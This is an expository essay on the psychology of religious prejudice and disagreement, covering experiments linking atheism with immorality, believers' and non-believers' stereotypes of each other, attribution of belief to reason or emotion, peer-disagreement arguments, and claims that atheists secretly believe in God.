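Church membership made no difference. The lack of a community to keep atheists in line did not seem to be why people thought they were dangerous, although research suggests that community is a large part of how religion influences behaviour.

The error rate also depends on how common a group is. A teacher is far more likely to be Christian than Buddhist, so "a teacher who is a Christian" is the more probable description whatever the story. This makes the very low figures for small religions hard to interpret. But group size cannot explain why people chose the non-believer more often than the Christian, since Americans know that there are more Christians.

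The results are also easy to overstate. They concern whether people assume a criminal is an atheist, not how likely people think atheists are to commit crimes. Someone could think that atheists are five times as likely as believers to become serial killers and still think that almost no atheists do.

### The same test in 13 countries

Gervais, Xygalatas and colleagues (2017) repeated the serial-killer experiment with 3,256 people for *Global evidence of extreme intuitive moral prejudice against atheists*. The second option made the killer either a religious believer or someone who does not believe in gods. Overall, an estimated 58% made the error for the atheist and 30% for the believer. These are the estimates for 9 of the 13 countries:

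| Country | Atheist | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| India | 77% | 34% |
| Singapore | 75% | 29% |
| United Arab Emirates | 71% | 24% |
| China | 70% | 43% |
| United States | 64% | 26% |
| Netherlands | 49% | 28% |
| United Kingdom | 48% | 30% |
| New Zealand | 43% | 31% |
| Finland | 29% | 27% |

The gap was smaller in secular countries, but only Finland had practically none. The evidence from New Zealand was inconclusive. The participants had an average age of 25 and many were students, so the figures do not represent whole populations.

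Follow-up studies addressed some objections. People made the same association when the man had merely left a restaurant without paying. They associated the killer more with disbelief in God than with disbelief in evolution, vaccines, horoscopes or global warming, so they were not simply suspicious of anyone who rejects a common belief. After reading about a priest who had molested boys for decades, they were more likely to choose "a priest who does not believe in God" than a priest who does.

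Even atheists seem to associate atheists with immorality. In the 2014 experiments, 163 atheists made more errors for atheist characters than for others. In the 13 countries, the statistical model predicted that people with no belief at all would make the error 52% of the time for an atheist and 28% for a believer. That prediction relies on the trend among all participants. When Gervais and colleagues analysed the 553 atheists separately, the estimates were 61% and 50%, a difference less than half as large but still very unlikely to be due to chance.

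Mallinas and Conway (2021) dispute the idea that atheists see themselves as immoral. In three studies of Americans, both religious and non-religious participants rated members of their own group as more moral than members of the other. The two results can both be true. An atheist may sincerely judge atheists to be at least as good as Christians, yet have absorbed from films, proverbs and her upbringing the idea that a murderer is godless. Her quick answer to a trick question would reflect that idea, but she has time to reject it when rating a group's morality.

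### Killers and helpers

Dayer, Aswamenakul and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful*, asked whether people also connect faith with goodness. They kept the story of the serial killer and added a "serial helper", who fosters stray animals as a child, and as an adult gives food and clothes to homeless people and sometimes a bed for the night. They tested 744 Americans and 358 New Zealanders. The estimated error rates were:

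| Second option | US, killer | US, helper | New Zealand, killer | New Zealand, helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not believe in God | 64% | 4% | 45% | 5% |
| Believes in God | 18% | 60% | 27% | 49% |
| Gap | 46 points | 56 points | 18 points | 44 points |

The results for the killer confirmed the earlier American finding and this time showed a clear gap in New Zealand. Because the gap was larger for the helper, Dayer and colleagues conclude that people link faith with virtue more strongly than they link atheism with evil, and they suggest that the first link may drive the prejudice against atheists. They also report that participants in the United States were 19 times as likely to make the error for a believing helper as for an atheist one, and 3.6 times as likely to make it for an atheist killer as for a believing one. These ratios exaggerate the contrast, because dividing by a rate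 as small as 4% gives a very large number. The American gaps differ by only 10 percentage points.

The same figures can also support a different conclusion, that people's image of atheists depends more on moral conduct than their image of believers does. Between the killer's story and the helper's, the American error rate for atheists fell by 60 points, while the rate for believers rose by 42. In New Zealand the changes were 40 and 22 points. The experiment had no story about a man who was neither good nor bad, which would have helped to show which group people see as further from the ordinary. It does show that the prejudice against atheists is accompanied by a favorable bias toward believers, which even participants with little faith shared.

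People also associate atheists with some good qualities. Moon, Krems and Cohen (2021) used the same kind of question in *Is there anything good about atheists?*, with about 400 Americans in each of the first two experiments. Participants linked being fun, open-minded and scientific with atheism, and the opposite traits with religion. Highly religious people agreed about fun and science but were less likely to see atheists as open-minded, according to the British Psychological Society. The distrust is therefore specific to morals and not the result of a general dislike of atheists.

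Americans stereotype agnostics as immoral to the same degree as atheists, PsyPost reports. In a nationally representative survey from 2014, Edgell, Hartmann and colleagues found that moral concerns about atheists also affected opinions of people who call themselves spiritual but not religious. Their paper, *Atheists and Other Cultural Outsiders*, traces hostility to atheists partly to those concerns and partly to the view that religion is the moral foundation of American citizenship. Someone who holds that view may distrust atheists as citizens without thinking that they steal.

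### How political outsiders think evangelicals are

Stereotypes of religious people in the United States are often political. In *Promising Revelations*, Xu, Coffin and colleagues (2024) compared what Americans think of several religious groups with what members of those groups said about themselves. Their employer, More in Common, is a non-partisan organisation that works to reduce political division. YouGov interviewed 4,200 adults online in autumn 2023, with extra samples of Jews, Muslims and Latter-day Saints, and questioned 2,000 of the adults again in January 2024. It weighted the results to match the US citizen population. Five foundations and funding programmes, several of which support religious or civic cooperation, paid for the work. The report's message, that Americans are less divided than they think, suits More in Common's purpose, but the samples are large and the method is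 standard.

People who were not evangelicals, a group that includes most Catholics and many Protestants as well as non-believers, made these estimates:

| Question | Outsiders' estimate | Evangelicals' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelicals who are Republican | 63% | 46% |
| Evangelicals whose party is their most important identity | 41% | 4% |

The second error is more striking, and Xu and colleagues stress that the estimate was ten times too high. But people overestimate almost any small share. The rescaling model, with the weight of 0.24 and prior of 54% that fitted the guesses YouGov collected about the size of religious groups, would turn a true 4% into an estimate of about 35%, leaving only 6 of the 37 points of error unexplained.

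The error about Republicans is smaller, but more of it seems to come from people's image of evangelicals. Under the model, the actual figure of 46% would lead to an estimate of about 52%, but the public's estimate was 63%. This comparison is rough because the model's weight and prior come from a different kind of question. Some respondents may also have counted evangelicals who vote Republican but don't consider themselves members of the party, which would make their estimate closer to the truth.

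The survey found a similar error about tolerance. Religious pluralism, meaning a country in which members of every faith feel at home, has the support of 78% of evangelicals and 75% of Muslims, but the public thought only about half of each group supported it. Rescaling alone would lead people to guess about 60% for both groups, roughly 10 points higher than they did.

The evangelicals' answers imperfectly measure how political they are. Someone who puts her faith or her family first may still vote for the same party in every election and think of that vote as part of her faith. The 4% is good evidence that few evangelicals think of themselves primarily as Republicans or Democrats, but weaker evidence about how much politics shapes their lives.

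Democrats and independents who overestimated the Republican share among evangelicals tended to have a lower opinion of all evangelicals. Xu and colleagues call this "collateral contempt", dislike of a party that extends to a religious group. The survey cannot show whether the overestimate contributes to the dislike or the reverse. Americans, and Republicans especially, also greatly overestimate how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics.

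### What each side expects the other to think

More than half of American evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and Latter-day Saints told More in Common that people judge their group more than other groups. They could be right, but checking requires knowing what the other side really thinks. For *Meta-stereotypes of Groups with Opposite Religious Views*, Saroglou, Yzerbyt and Kaschten (2011) asked 47 believers and 53 non-believers in French-speaking Belgium what they thought of the other group and how they believed the other group saw them.

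Participants read descriptions of behaviour that represented eight traits, such as honesty and dogmatism. For each behaviour, they estimated the percentage of the other group who act that way. Then they went through the list again and estimated how the other group sees theirs. The table gives the average for each trait, out of 100:

| Trait | Non-believers expected | Believers' actual rating of them | Believers expected | Non-believers' actual rating of them |
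|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 48 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| Altruism | 50 | 60 | 66 | 64 |
| Extraversion | 57 | 50 | 45 | 47 |
| Impulsivity | 62 | 53 | 45 | 41 |
| Hedonism | 69 | 60 | 47 | 43 |
| Conservatism | 34 | 46 | 65 | 73 |
| Dogmatism | 48 | 51 | 50 | 61 |
| Competence | 57 | 60 | 59 | 58 |

Non-believers were off by 8 points on average, and believers by 4. The two groups gave each other almost the same rating for honesty, but non-believers expected believers to rate them lower on honesty and altruism than believers did. Believers judged their own reputation well, except that they did not realise how dogmatic non-believers find them and somewhat underestimated how conservative they seem.

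A mismatch between the questions could explain part of this. Participants gave the percentage of the other group who behave in a certain way, but for the expected ratings they gave the percentage of the other group who attribute that behaviour to them. Suppose every believer thinks that 60% of non-believers live for pleasure. A non-believer who knew this might give an expected rating of 100%, because every believer thinks it of most non-believers. The mismatch could therefore push expectations towards the ends of the scale, and non-believers' expectations for hedonism, impulsivity and conservatism were all too extreme. It does not explain why non-believers expected a lower rating for honesty than they got, while believers who answered the same questions predicted theirs exactly.

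Saroglou and colleagues offer two main explanations. Members of a minority may exaggerate how badly the majority thinks of them, or believers may have held back negative opinions out of kindness or to make a good impression. The conjunction experiments support the second explanation, since people in the neighbouring Netherlands linked a serial killer with atheism far more than with religion. Belgian non-believers may have been wrong about what believers would write on a form but closer to the truth about believers' first impressions.

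The sample and measures limit these findings. One researcher recruited the participants through her acquaintances, who then brought in others, so many of the believers and non-believers may have moved in the same circles and got on better than strangers would. Most of the believers were Christians in a traditionally Catholic country. The study measured each trait with two or three questions whose answers agreed only loosely. Saroglou and colleagues call the study exploratory.

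Expecting distrust may change how people behave. Researchers at Ohio University found that Christians favoured fellow Christians over atheists, while atheists did not favour fellow atheists, as Eric Dolan reported for PsyPost in 2017. The atheists seemed to be trying to counter the stereotype that they are immoral. If so, their fairness to Christians was partly a response to what they thought Christians expected of them.

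### Where the stereotypes match the research

Belgian believers and non-believers largely agreed about how they differ. Both groups saw non-believers as more impulsive and pleasure-seeking, and believers as more conservative. In their review of personality research, Saroglou and colleagues found the same differences on average, but little or no consistent connection between religion and intelligence or extraversion.

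The review also found that religious people tend to be more helpful, which fits the link between faith and kindness in the American experiments. Much of that evidence is self-reported, though, and religious people are more likely than others to give answers that make them look good. The stereotype may therefore be true but exaggerated.

Dogmatism is a harder case. Some studies find that religious people are more closed-minded, but the connection is stronger for fundamentalism than for ordinary religious belief. Non-believers who rated believers at 61 may have been thinking of the strictest ones. The study could not test how inaccurate their ratings were, because nobody rated their own group.

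### Warmer in private

People may also misjudge their own side's attitudes towards the other. In the three American studies by Strosser and colleagues, participants favoured religious believers over atheists, both in their attitudes and in how they planned to treat them. But they were more willing to do something friendly for an atheist when other people were unlikely to find out. Strosser and colleagues see this as pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their goodwill towards atheists because they think others disapprove, so everyone sees less goodwill than there is.

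The evidence is indirect. People who treat atheists better in private than in public must think that doing so publicly would hurt them socially, but they could be right. Pluralistic ignorance requires them to be wrong about what most other people privately think. Comparing people's actual attitudes with others' guesses about them would test this more directly.

More recent experiments suggest one reason public attitudes are colder. PsyPost describes research in which people who said they distrusted atheists, or refused to date them, seemed much more devout to others. Participants who identified strongly with their religion agreed with more anti-atheist statements when researchers told them to show their religious identity, and with fewer when told to hide it. A churchgoer might therefore complain about atheists to show her friends she is serious about her faith, and her friends might take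 the complaint as her real opinion and join in.

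## How each side explains the other's beliefs

In 1998 Michael Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic* magazine, and Frank Sulloway, a social scientist at MIT, asked Americans why they believed in God and why they thought other people did. *Who believes in God?* (Shermer, 2007) quotes a 22-year-old law student who believed in a creator because he could see no other explanation for the universe. The student wrote that other people believe "to give their lives purpose and meaning". An evangelical journalist cited ample evidence for an intelligent designer, but thought others believed out of an emotional need for comfort.

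### Reasons for oneself and reasons for others

According to a review in American Scientist, Shermer and Sulloway first surveyed more than 1,700 members of the Skeptics Society, which Shermer directs, and then polled 10,000 randomly chosen Americans. People answered in their own words, and some attached several typed pages. The researchers used replies to a preliminary survey to draw up eleven categories of reasons. These were the most common, with a dash where a reason did not make the published list:

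| Reason | For one's own belief | For other people's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Design, beauty or complexity of the world | 28.6% | 6.0% |
| Experience of God in everyday life | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Comfort, meaning and purpose | 10.3% | 26.3% |
| The Bible | 9.8% | – |
| Faith, or a need to believe in something | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| A religious upbringing | – | 22.4% |
| Fear of death and the unknown | – | 9.1% |

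Believers tend to expect other people to share their opinions, but these believers did not expect others to share their reasons, which is the opposite of what projection would produce.

Shermer and Sulloway divided reasons for believing in God into rational ones, which included design and the experience of God, and emotional ones. Comparing the reasons people gave for their own belief with those they gave for other people's, in a sample of 1,356, they found an odds ratio of 8.8. In *Why People Believe Weird Things*, Shermer concludes that people are nearly nine times more likely to attribute their own belief to rational reasons than other people's, but this overstates the result. If the other reasons in the table, apart from the Bible, count as emotional, then rational reasons make up about 73% of the answers people gave for themselves and 24% of those they gave for others, so the first share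 is about three times as large. The factor of eight or nine is the ratio between the odds of giving a rational reason, which are 2.7 to 1 for oneself and 0.31 to 1 for others.

"Experience of God" also fits oddly in the rational group. One respondent, a Catholic computer scientist, wrote that a conversion experience and later contacts in prayer were the only basis for his faith. If experience counts as emotional, only 42% of the reasons people give for their own beliefs are rational, compared with 6% of the reasons they give for others' beliefs. Most people then no longer credit themselves with rational reasons, but the contrast between themselves and others is as strong as before.

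The sample is a bigger problem. If the 1,356 are people, the comparison includes about one in seven of those polled. If they are answers, and most people gave two, it includes about half as many. People who return a survey about God, some with typed essays, have probably thought about the subject more than people who throw it away.

### Whether the difference is a bias

Shermer and Sulloway call their finding an intellectual attribution bias, in which people attribute their own beliefs to reason and other people's to emotion. However, this difference alone does not show a bias, because both explanations could be accurate.

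The 6.0% is the share of answers about other people that gave the design of the world as the reason for belief, not an estimate that 6% of believers rely on it. Design was the most common reason respondents gave for their own belief, so anyone who knew those answers and named only the most common reason would have named design. Respondents were therefore poor at predicting what others would say. They might still have been right about why others believe, if those people were wrong about their own reasons.

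One explanation is that people know more about their own thinking than about other people's. A woman who has spent years reading about the origin of the universe remembers doing so. She has not watched her neighbours read, but she has seen them bring their children to church, so she might reasonably guess that their beliefs come from their upbringing. If she is wrong, the cause is missing information rather than vanity.

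People may also be right about why others believe but leave something out when they explain their own belief. In the same survey, the two strongest predictors of belief in God were a religious upbringing and religious parents. The 22.4% who said other people believe because of their upbringing had therefore named the best predictor in the data. But upbringing was not among the top five reasons people gave for their own belief. The law student who could see no other explanation for the universe, for example, had very religious parents.

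The law student may still have been right about himself. "Why do you believe in God?" can be a request for a justification or for a cause. People usually hear it as a request for a justification when the question is about them, and for a cause when it is about somebody else. The student's upbringing may have made him open to the idea of a creator, and the existence of the universe may be his best reason for still believing in one. A fair comparison would require asking about causes both times or justifications both times.

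Margaret Wertheim, reviewing Shermer's *How We Believe* for Salon (1999), accepted people's own accounts of why they believe. Only one in ten of those surveyed cited comfort, so she concluded that secular writers are wrong to treat consolation as the main source of faith. Her conclusion holds for the reasons people give. But Shermer thinks clever people are "skilled at defending beliefs they arrived at for non-smart reasons", so a believer who cites an argument from design might have found it after coming to believe. The survey can't show which view is right, because it recorded what people wrote and not how they came to believe.

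Non-believers could answer the question about other people but not the one about their own belief in God. If the totals include their answers, part of the difference comes from comparing believers with non-believers rather than from how people see themselves and others.

### Oneself, one's own side and the other side

For a believer, "other people who believe in God" are members of her own group, so the survey did not test how people explain their opponents' views. Jared Kenworthy treated the three cases separately in *Explaining the belief in God for self, in-group, and out-group targets* (2003). In 2002, he and the psychologist Norman Miller had examined how people explain attitudes in general, distinguishing explanations based on outside influence, emotion and reason.

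Comparing how believers explain their own views, those of fellow believers and those of atheists helps separate two errors that the 1998 survey does not distinguish. A believer who simply thinks she is more thoughtful than everyone else will explain her own belief by reasons, and the views of both fellow believers and atheists by upbringing and emotion. A believer who is loyal to her side will explain fellow believers' faith by reasons too, and only atheists' views by upbringing and emotion. The answers in the table look more like the first pattern. So do the results of the prayer study, in which believers expected a disappointment to weaken other people's faith more than their own. A believer can also make both errors at once, in which case she would explain atheists' views least favorably.

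The same test would need different questions for an atheist. Because she doesn't believe in God, a fair test would ask her to explain her own disbelief, other atheists' disbelief and believers' belief. If she attributed belief to a wish for comfort and disbelief to the weakness of the evidence, she might be showing loyalty to her side, or she might just think the evidence is weak.

Disbelief also has causes other than arguments. McDiarmid (2021) tested whether the way someone became an atheist affected how much people disliked, distrusted or pitied them. The experiment covered four routes: analytical resistance to religious ideas, a lack of motivation to believe in gods, difficulty conceiving of beings that nobody can observe, and little exposure to displays of religion. Only the analytical route involves weighing religious claims. Atheists who dislike hearing other people's belief attributed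 to their parents might equally dislike having their own disbelief explained that way.

### Naive realism

In the mid-1990s Lee Ross, who had run the sandwich-board experiment, and Andrew Ward used the term "naive realism" for a way of thinking that would lead people to dismiss their opponents like this. According to *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004), people feel that they see things as they are, so they expect other reasonable people with the same information to see them the same way. When someone doesn't, they conclude that the person must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

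People who expect others to agree with them overestimate how widely their views are shared, an error called false consensus. The way they explain disagreement then leads them to dismiss those who disagree. Ross found both tendencies in students who refused to wear a sandwich board.

Pronin and colleagues argue that people see others as more prone to bias than themselves, especially those who disagree with them. They cite a 1973 experiment in which participants relied more on character to explain their peers' choices of girlfriend and academic subject than to explain their own. Other research found that partisans on an issue see the news media as hostile to their side, and that people in a dispute are too optimistic about how a neutral third party will rule.

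The other part of their explanation is about introspection. Suppose a television guest impresses a woman, and she wonders whether this is because he is a leader of her own religion. She searches her mind for signs of favouritism and finds only that his arguments seemed good. But people can rarely detect their own bias this way, so the search reassures her whether or not she was biased. If a friend of another faith reports the same search with the same result, she gives it much less weight than her own.

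This explanation fits the 1998 survey better than naive realism alone does. Most of the believers surveyed were presumably explaining the beliefs of people who agreed with them, so they had no disagreement to account for. But a believer who looks inward will notice the argument that convinces her and not the effect of thirty years of going to church.

People can be confident without noticing that they have considered only one explanation. Shermer describes a 1994 study by Deanna Kuhn, who played people a recording of a real murder trial. Most first made up a story of what had happened and then looked for evidence that fitted it. Those who considered only one story were the most confident.

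A person who sees bias in an opponent may be right, since some people are more biased than others. But the evidence shows that people tend to see bias in opponents whether or not it is there, so the impression is a weak sign of actual bias.

### The argument from common consent

Philosophers have long argued over whether the number of believers is a reason to believe. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, Velleius, a follower of Epicurus, argues that the gods must exist because all peoples believe in them without being made to by law or custom. His opponent Cotta asks how Velleius can know what all peoples think. He adds that Athens banished the philosopher Protagoras for doubting the gods, and that this probably made others slower to admit their own doubts. Gervais and Najle suspected a similar reluctance among Americans when they tried to count hidden atheists.

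Thomas Kelly (2011) returned to the argument for God's existence from widespread belief in *Consensus Gentium*, Latin for "the agreement of the peoples". Widespread belief can count as evidence even if the majority is not always right. If people are at all more likely to believe in God when he exists than when he does not, each believer is slight evidence for his existence and each non-believer is slight evidence against it.

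Suppose a town has 100 adults, 60 of them believers. Each decided independently and has a 55% chance of being right about God, whether or not God exists. Each believer's opinion then multiplies the odds that God exists by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, and each non-believer's opinion divides them by the same amount. The 40 non-believers cancel out 40 of the believers, and the remaining 20 believers together multiply the odds by about 55. Someone who began undecided should then put the odds that God exists at about 55 to 1.

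The result of this calculation depends heavily on the count. With moderately sorted friendships, believers in the earlier example estimated that 62% of the town believed, and non-believers estimated 42%. If each group trusts its own estimate, believers arrive at odds of about 123 to 1 that God exists, and non-believers at about 25 to 1 against.

The result depends even more on how people came to believe. If the 100 adults each copied one of five teachers, 20 to a teacher, and three of the teachers believed in God, the town contains only five independent judgments. The two teachers who didn't believe cancel out two who did, which leaves odds of 1.22 to 1, the same as from asking one person.

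A non-believer who thinks that believers copied their parents, but that non-believers worked things out for themselves, will count 3 judgments for God's existence and 40 against, which gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 against. A believer who assumes the reverse will count 60 for and 2 against, which gives odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favour. In this example, misjudging why people believe distorts the odds far more than misjudging how many do.

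The believers in Shermer and Sulloway's survey would have trouble using the common-consent argument, which treats widespread belief in God as evidence that God exists. If most other people believe because of their upbringing or for comfort, the number of believers is weak evidence. Anyone using the argument has to take other believers' reasons more seriously than these respondents did.

The argument depends on the 55% figure, which is made up. If people would be just as likely to believe in God whether or not he existed, the factor for each believer is 1, and the number of believers makes no difference. The argument also supports only what believers agree on, which may be just that some kind of God or universal spirit exists.

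### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call someone as intelligent, careful and well informed as you an epistemic peer. They disagree about how much you should lower your confidence when you learn that a peer has studied the same question and come to the opposite conclusion.

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Richard Feldman (2007) considers two people who have told each other all their evidence. He argues that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to a claim, so they cannot both be reasonable if one still believes it and the other still disbelieves it. He concludes that if neither has a special reason to trust her own judgment over the other's, both should suspend judgment.

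Some believers reply that they have evidence they cannot share, such as a sense that God is present. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has similarly suggested that in philosophical disputes he may have some insight that he cannot put into words and that equally able opponents lack. Feldman answers that the opponent can say the same, and that each of them knows it. The work on introspection suggests that this answer persuades so few people because their own insight feels like evidence to them, while another person's report of an insight sounds like a symptom of bias.

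Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, offers a rule. Before thinking about the question, ask how likely you would be to be the one who is right if the two of you disagreed. That should be your confidence after you find out that you do. For a yes-or-no question on which two people make independent mistakes, let a be your chance of being right and b the other person's. Then:

confidence that you are right = a(1 − b) ÷ [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

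If you are right 80% of the time, your confidence after a disagreement depends on how reliable you think the other person is:

| Other person is right | Your confidence after disagreeing |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 50% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 80% |

In the last row, the other person is no more accurate than a coin toss, so their disagreement gives you no reason to be less confident. Deciding that an opponent's view is purely emotional has the same effect.

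Elga's main argument is that disagreement alone is not a good reason to think the other person is less reliable. He imagines two friends who watch horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. He says it would be absurd for one to conclude that the other has worse eyesight just because they keep disagreeing. Naive realism encourages people to make this inference.

Kelly has objected that giving both people's opinions equal weight ignores the evidence they started with. If one person weighed that evidence correctly and the other did not, the first has a better reason for her view, even though the two looked equally competent beforehand. This seems right about who is justified, but it is hard to apply, since each person will think they were the one who weighed the evidence correctly.

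Elga allows an exception for disputes like the one over abortion, where the two sides also disagree about many connected questions, so each may already think the other unreliable on the whole subject. Believers and atheists are often in this position, because they disagree about miracles, scripture and life after death as well as about God. Critics object that the exception excuses people from reconsidering their views exactly when they should. Anyone who judges an opponent's reliability by a list of disagreements should also check that the disagreements are real, since Christians in Simpson and Rios's study perceived a disagreement with atheists over compassion that barely existed.

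### A believer and an atheist dismiss each other

Ruth believes in God and her colleague Daniel does not. They have read many of the same books and respect each other's judgment about everything else. Ruth says that the order of nature makes a creator likely, while Daniel says that the suffering in nature makes a good creator unlikely.

Ruth privately thinks that Daniel gave up religion because he fell out with his devout father. Daniel thinks that Ruth believes because she grew up in a Methodist family and finds the idea of heaven comforting. Neither doubts the other's sincerity, unlike some people, who say that atheists secretly believe in God or that believers do not really believe.

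Ruth and Daniel are each 80% sure of being right, and each thinks the other's opinion is no more reliable than a coin toss. By the formula, both should stay 80% sure. But each believes the other is less reliable, so at least one of them is wrong about that.

Ruth and Daniel can both cite the same data. Shermer lists a religious upbringing and a lack of conflict with one's parents among the strongest predictors of belief in God. The first supports Daniel's explanation of Ruth's belief, and the second supports Ruth's explanation of Daniel's disbelief, since it implies that conflict with parents predicts disbelief. If each accepts only the finding that explains the other's view, nothing changes. If they accept both and discount their own and each other's opinions by the same amount, the formula gives 50%, whatever that amount is. Their opinions then cancel out, and they have to go back to arguing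 about nature.

### When the dismissal is fair

Ruth would need evidence about Daniel that is independent of his conclusion that there is no God. Suppose he used to find the arguments for God convincing, and told her so, but then quarrelled with his father and dropped those arguments within a week, without having come across a new objection. That would be good evidence that the quarrel changed his mind, and much better than knowing only that he is an atheist with a difficult father.

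Ruth would also need to show that the quarrel made Daniel less responsive to evidence, since an emotional event can also make someone more responsive. If Daniel had lost a child instead of his friendship with his father, grief might have distorted his judgment, but it might also have made him take seriously an argument about suffering he had previously dismissed. The test is whether he would have reached the same conclusion if the evidence had been different. If so, his disbelief is not evidence about God, and Ruth can leave it out of her count.

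A believer who attributes Daniel's doubts to hatred of his father still has to consider his arguments. If he asks why a good and all-powerful God would let children die of cancer, the question is equally hard whether he hates his father or loves him. His motives affect how much she should rely on his word, but she can think about the question without relying on it.

The same standard applies to Ruth. If her belief has survived a move to a secular city, a circle of atheist friends and a long illness in which it gave her no comfort, Daniel has poor grounds for saying that comfort or habit sustains it, and she has some grounds for trusting her own judgment on this question over his. But she has learned nothing about atheists who get on well with their fathers.

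## The claim that atheists secretly believe in God

Ruth thinks Daniel gave up religion because of a quarrel with his father, but she accepts that he gave it up. Some believers would not accept this, because they think atheists know there is a God and either lie about it or hide it from themselves. If they are right, there is no honest disagreement about God to explain.

### Suppressing the truth

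Christians who make this claim usually cite Romans 1:18–21. Paul writes there that God's power and divine nature are plain from the created world, and that people who suppress this truth by their wickedness have no excuse, because they knew God and did not honour him. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, taught that God has planted an awareness of divinity in every human mind. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Caligula, who he said showed the most contempt for the gods but also trembled most at any sign of their anger.

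The Canadian theologian Randal Rauser calls the modern version of this claim the Rebellion Thesis in *Is the Atheist My Neighbor?* (2015). On this view, atheists culpably suppress a natural disposition to believe in God because they hate him and want to sin without fear of punishment. Rauser, a Christian, argues that neither the Bible nor experience shows this to be true of atheists in general. The people Paul describes in Romans 1 go on to worship images of birds and animals, so Paul seems to have had idolaters in mind. He also writes that their thinking became futile and their hearts darkened, which could describe people who once knew God and no longer do.

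The philosopher David Berman traced the history of the claim in *A History of Atheism in Britain* (1988). Many British writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries accepted that there were "practical" atheists, who lived as if God would never judge them, but denied that anyone could sincerely conclude that there was no God. Yet a great many books of the period tried to refute atheism, which is odd if nobody held it. Berman argued that the denial helped to repress atheism, because people are less likely to adopt a position if everyone tells them that no sane person can hold it.

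Atheists also had good reason to keep quiet. In 1697 the Scottish authorities hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy. A 1782 reply to the clergyman and chemist Joseph Priestley discussed whether atheists existed. In its preface, a writer calling himself William Hammon answered, "I do declare upon my honour that I am one". Until people like Hammon spoke up, a believer who had never met an atheist might reasonably have thought there were none.

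### What "secretly" could mean

A survey asking believers whether atheists secretly believe in God would be hard to interpret, because the question could mean at least three things.

Daniel might be concealing a conscious belief, telling everyone that there is no God but praying in earnest every night. People do hide religious beliefs when they have something to lose. The Chinese Communist Party forbids its members to be religious, for example, but some are religious anyway. In the United States the pressure is mostly to appear religious, and people hide disbelief from pollsters. Gervais and Najle found no sign of widespread pretence among self-described atheists in their list experiments, though the experiments were imprecise.

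Daniel might instead believe in God unconsciously. He would sincerely say that he doesn't, but the belief would still affect his plans, the risks he takes and the conclusions he draws. He would act as if God were watching even when nothing had just reminded him of religion.

Or Daniel might have intuitions and feelings that conflict with what he thinks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but she does not secretly believe they are unequal. Similarly, Daniel might feel uneasy in a graveyard at night, or feel that a sunset was meant for him, and still sincerely think that there are no ghosts and no God.

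*The cognitive science of religion and Christian faith* sums up one strand of psychological research as finding that atheism is "only skin deep". The experiments in that strand mostly measure sweating, reaction times and snap judgments, and it is often unclear whether they detect a belief or an intuition.

### Daring God to do terrible things

Marjaana Lindeman of the University of Helsinki and her colleagues tested something like Calvin's point about Caligula. They recruited 16 atheists from a sceptics' group and 13 religious people from a Bible group, and had them read 36 sentences aloud while electrodes measured how much their fingers sweated (Jarrett, 2013, *Atheists as stressed as believers when daring God to do bad things*). Some sentences dared God to do something awful, such as having someone murder the speaker's parents. Some were offensive without mentioning God ("it's okay to kick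 a puppy in the face"), and the rest were neutral.

The atheists said they found the dares less unpleasant than the religious participants did, but they sweated about as much. This does not establish that the two groups reacted equally, because with so few people the study could easily have missed a difference of up to about three quarters of a standard deviation.

The dares were also about horrible events, which might upset anyone. The researchers therefore tested another 19 atheists and paired dares such as "I dare God to make me die of cancer" with wishes such as "I wish I would die of cancer". The dares produced more arousal than the wishes, so something about addressing God added to the effect of the horrible content.

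Atheists who sweat when daring God to do harm need not believe in God. Pacific Standard's *Emotional Reactions of Atheists May Reveal Echoes of Belief* lists the researchers' four possible explanations. Atheists' implicit reactions may differ from their explicit beliefs, they may be thinking of friends and family who take God seriously, they may find the idea of God absurd or unpleasant, or they may still be affected by a faith they used to have. The researchers cite a finding that three quarters of American atheists were once believers. Rees (2013), in *Atheists get sweaty when daring God*, adds that asking someone to do harm feels different from wishing for it, because a request might be granted. A person may react to the form of the request even if they know that nobody is listening.

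The experiment lacked a control in which atheists dared another figure they do not believe in, such as Zeus or Santa Claus. If "I dare Santa Claus to drown my parents" raised their arousal as much, the arousal would come from making such a request, not from belief in God. Trent Horn of the Catholic apologetics organisation Catholic Answers noticed this gap. In *Do Atheists Believe in God After All?* (2019), he writes that it would be unfair to conclude that every atheist secretly believes, though he suspects that most do not really see God as a delusion. Hall (2013), in *Daring God to Do Evil Makes Atheists Nervous*, an article for a Christian apologetics group, also doubted that much could be concluded.

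### Souls, ghosts and a glass floor

*Religious Intuitions and the Nature of "Belief"* (Alogna, Bering and colleagues, 2019) describes another famous demonstration, an unpublished study from 2000 in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues asked people to sell their souls to the experimenter. People were reluctant even if they said they had no soul, and even though they knew that the contract was not binding and that the experimenter would shred it.

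A person might refuse to sell her soul because she suspects a trick, or because she would feel silly or ashamed to have signed. She also gives up almost nothing by refusing, so a very small doubt would be enough. If she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she has a soul worth a million dollars to her, she should turn down anything under $100, but that doesn't make her a believer in souls. Believing in souls is also different from believing in God. Gervais (2025), in *Corrected by collegial commentators*, points out that atheism and strict naturalism are distinct, and that some atheists have lucky charms or are tempted by horoscopes.

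In a later experiment by Alogna's group, some participants heard that a university employee had recently died in the laboratory and that someone had seen his ghost there. A remote-controlled light then flickered. Participants who had heard the story had a stronger physical reaction than those who had not, whether or not they believed in an afterlife. But the comparison group heard nothing about a death, so the news of the death alone may have caused the difference.

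The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls reactions like these "aliefs," automatic responses that can conflict with what a person believes. Visitors to the glass Skywalk at the Grand Canyon may tremble even while fully trusting the engineers. Their decision to walk out onto the glass is better evidence of what they believe than their trembling.

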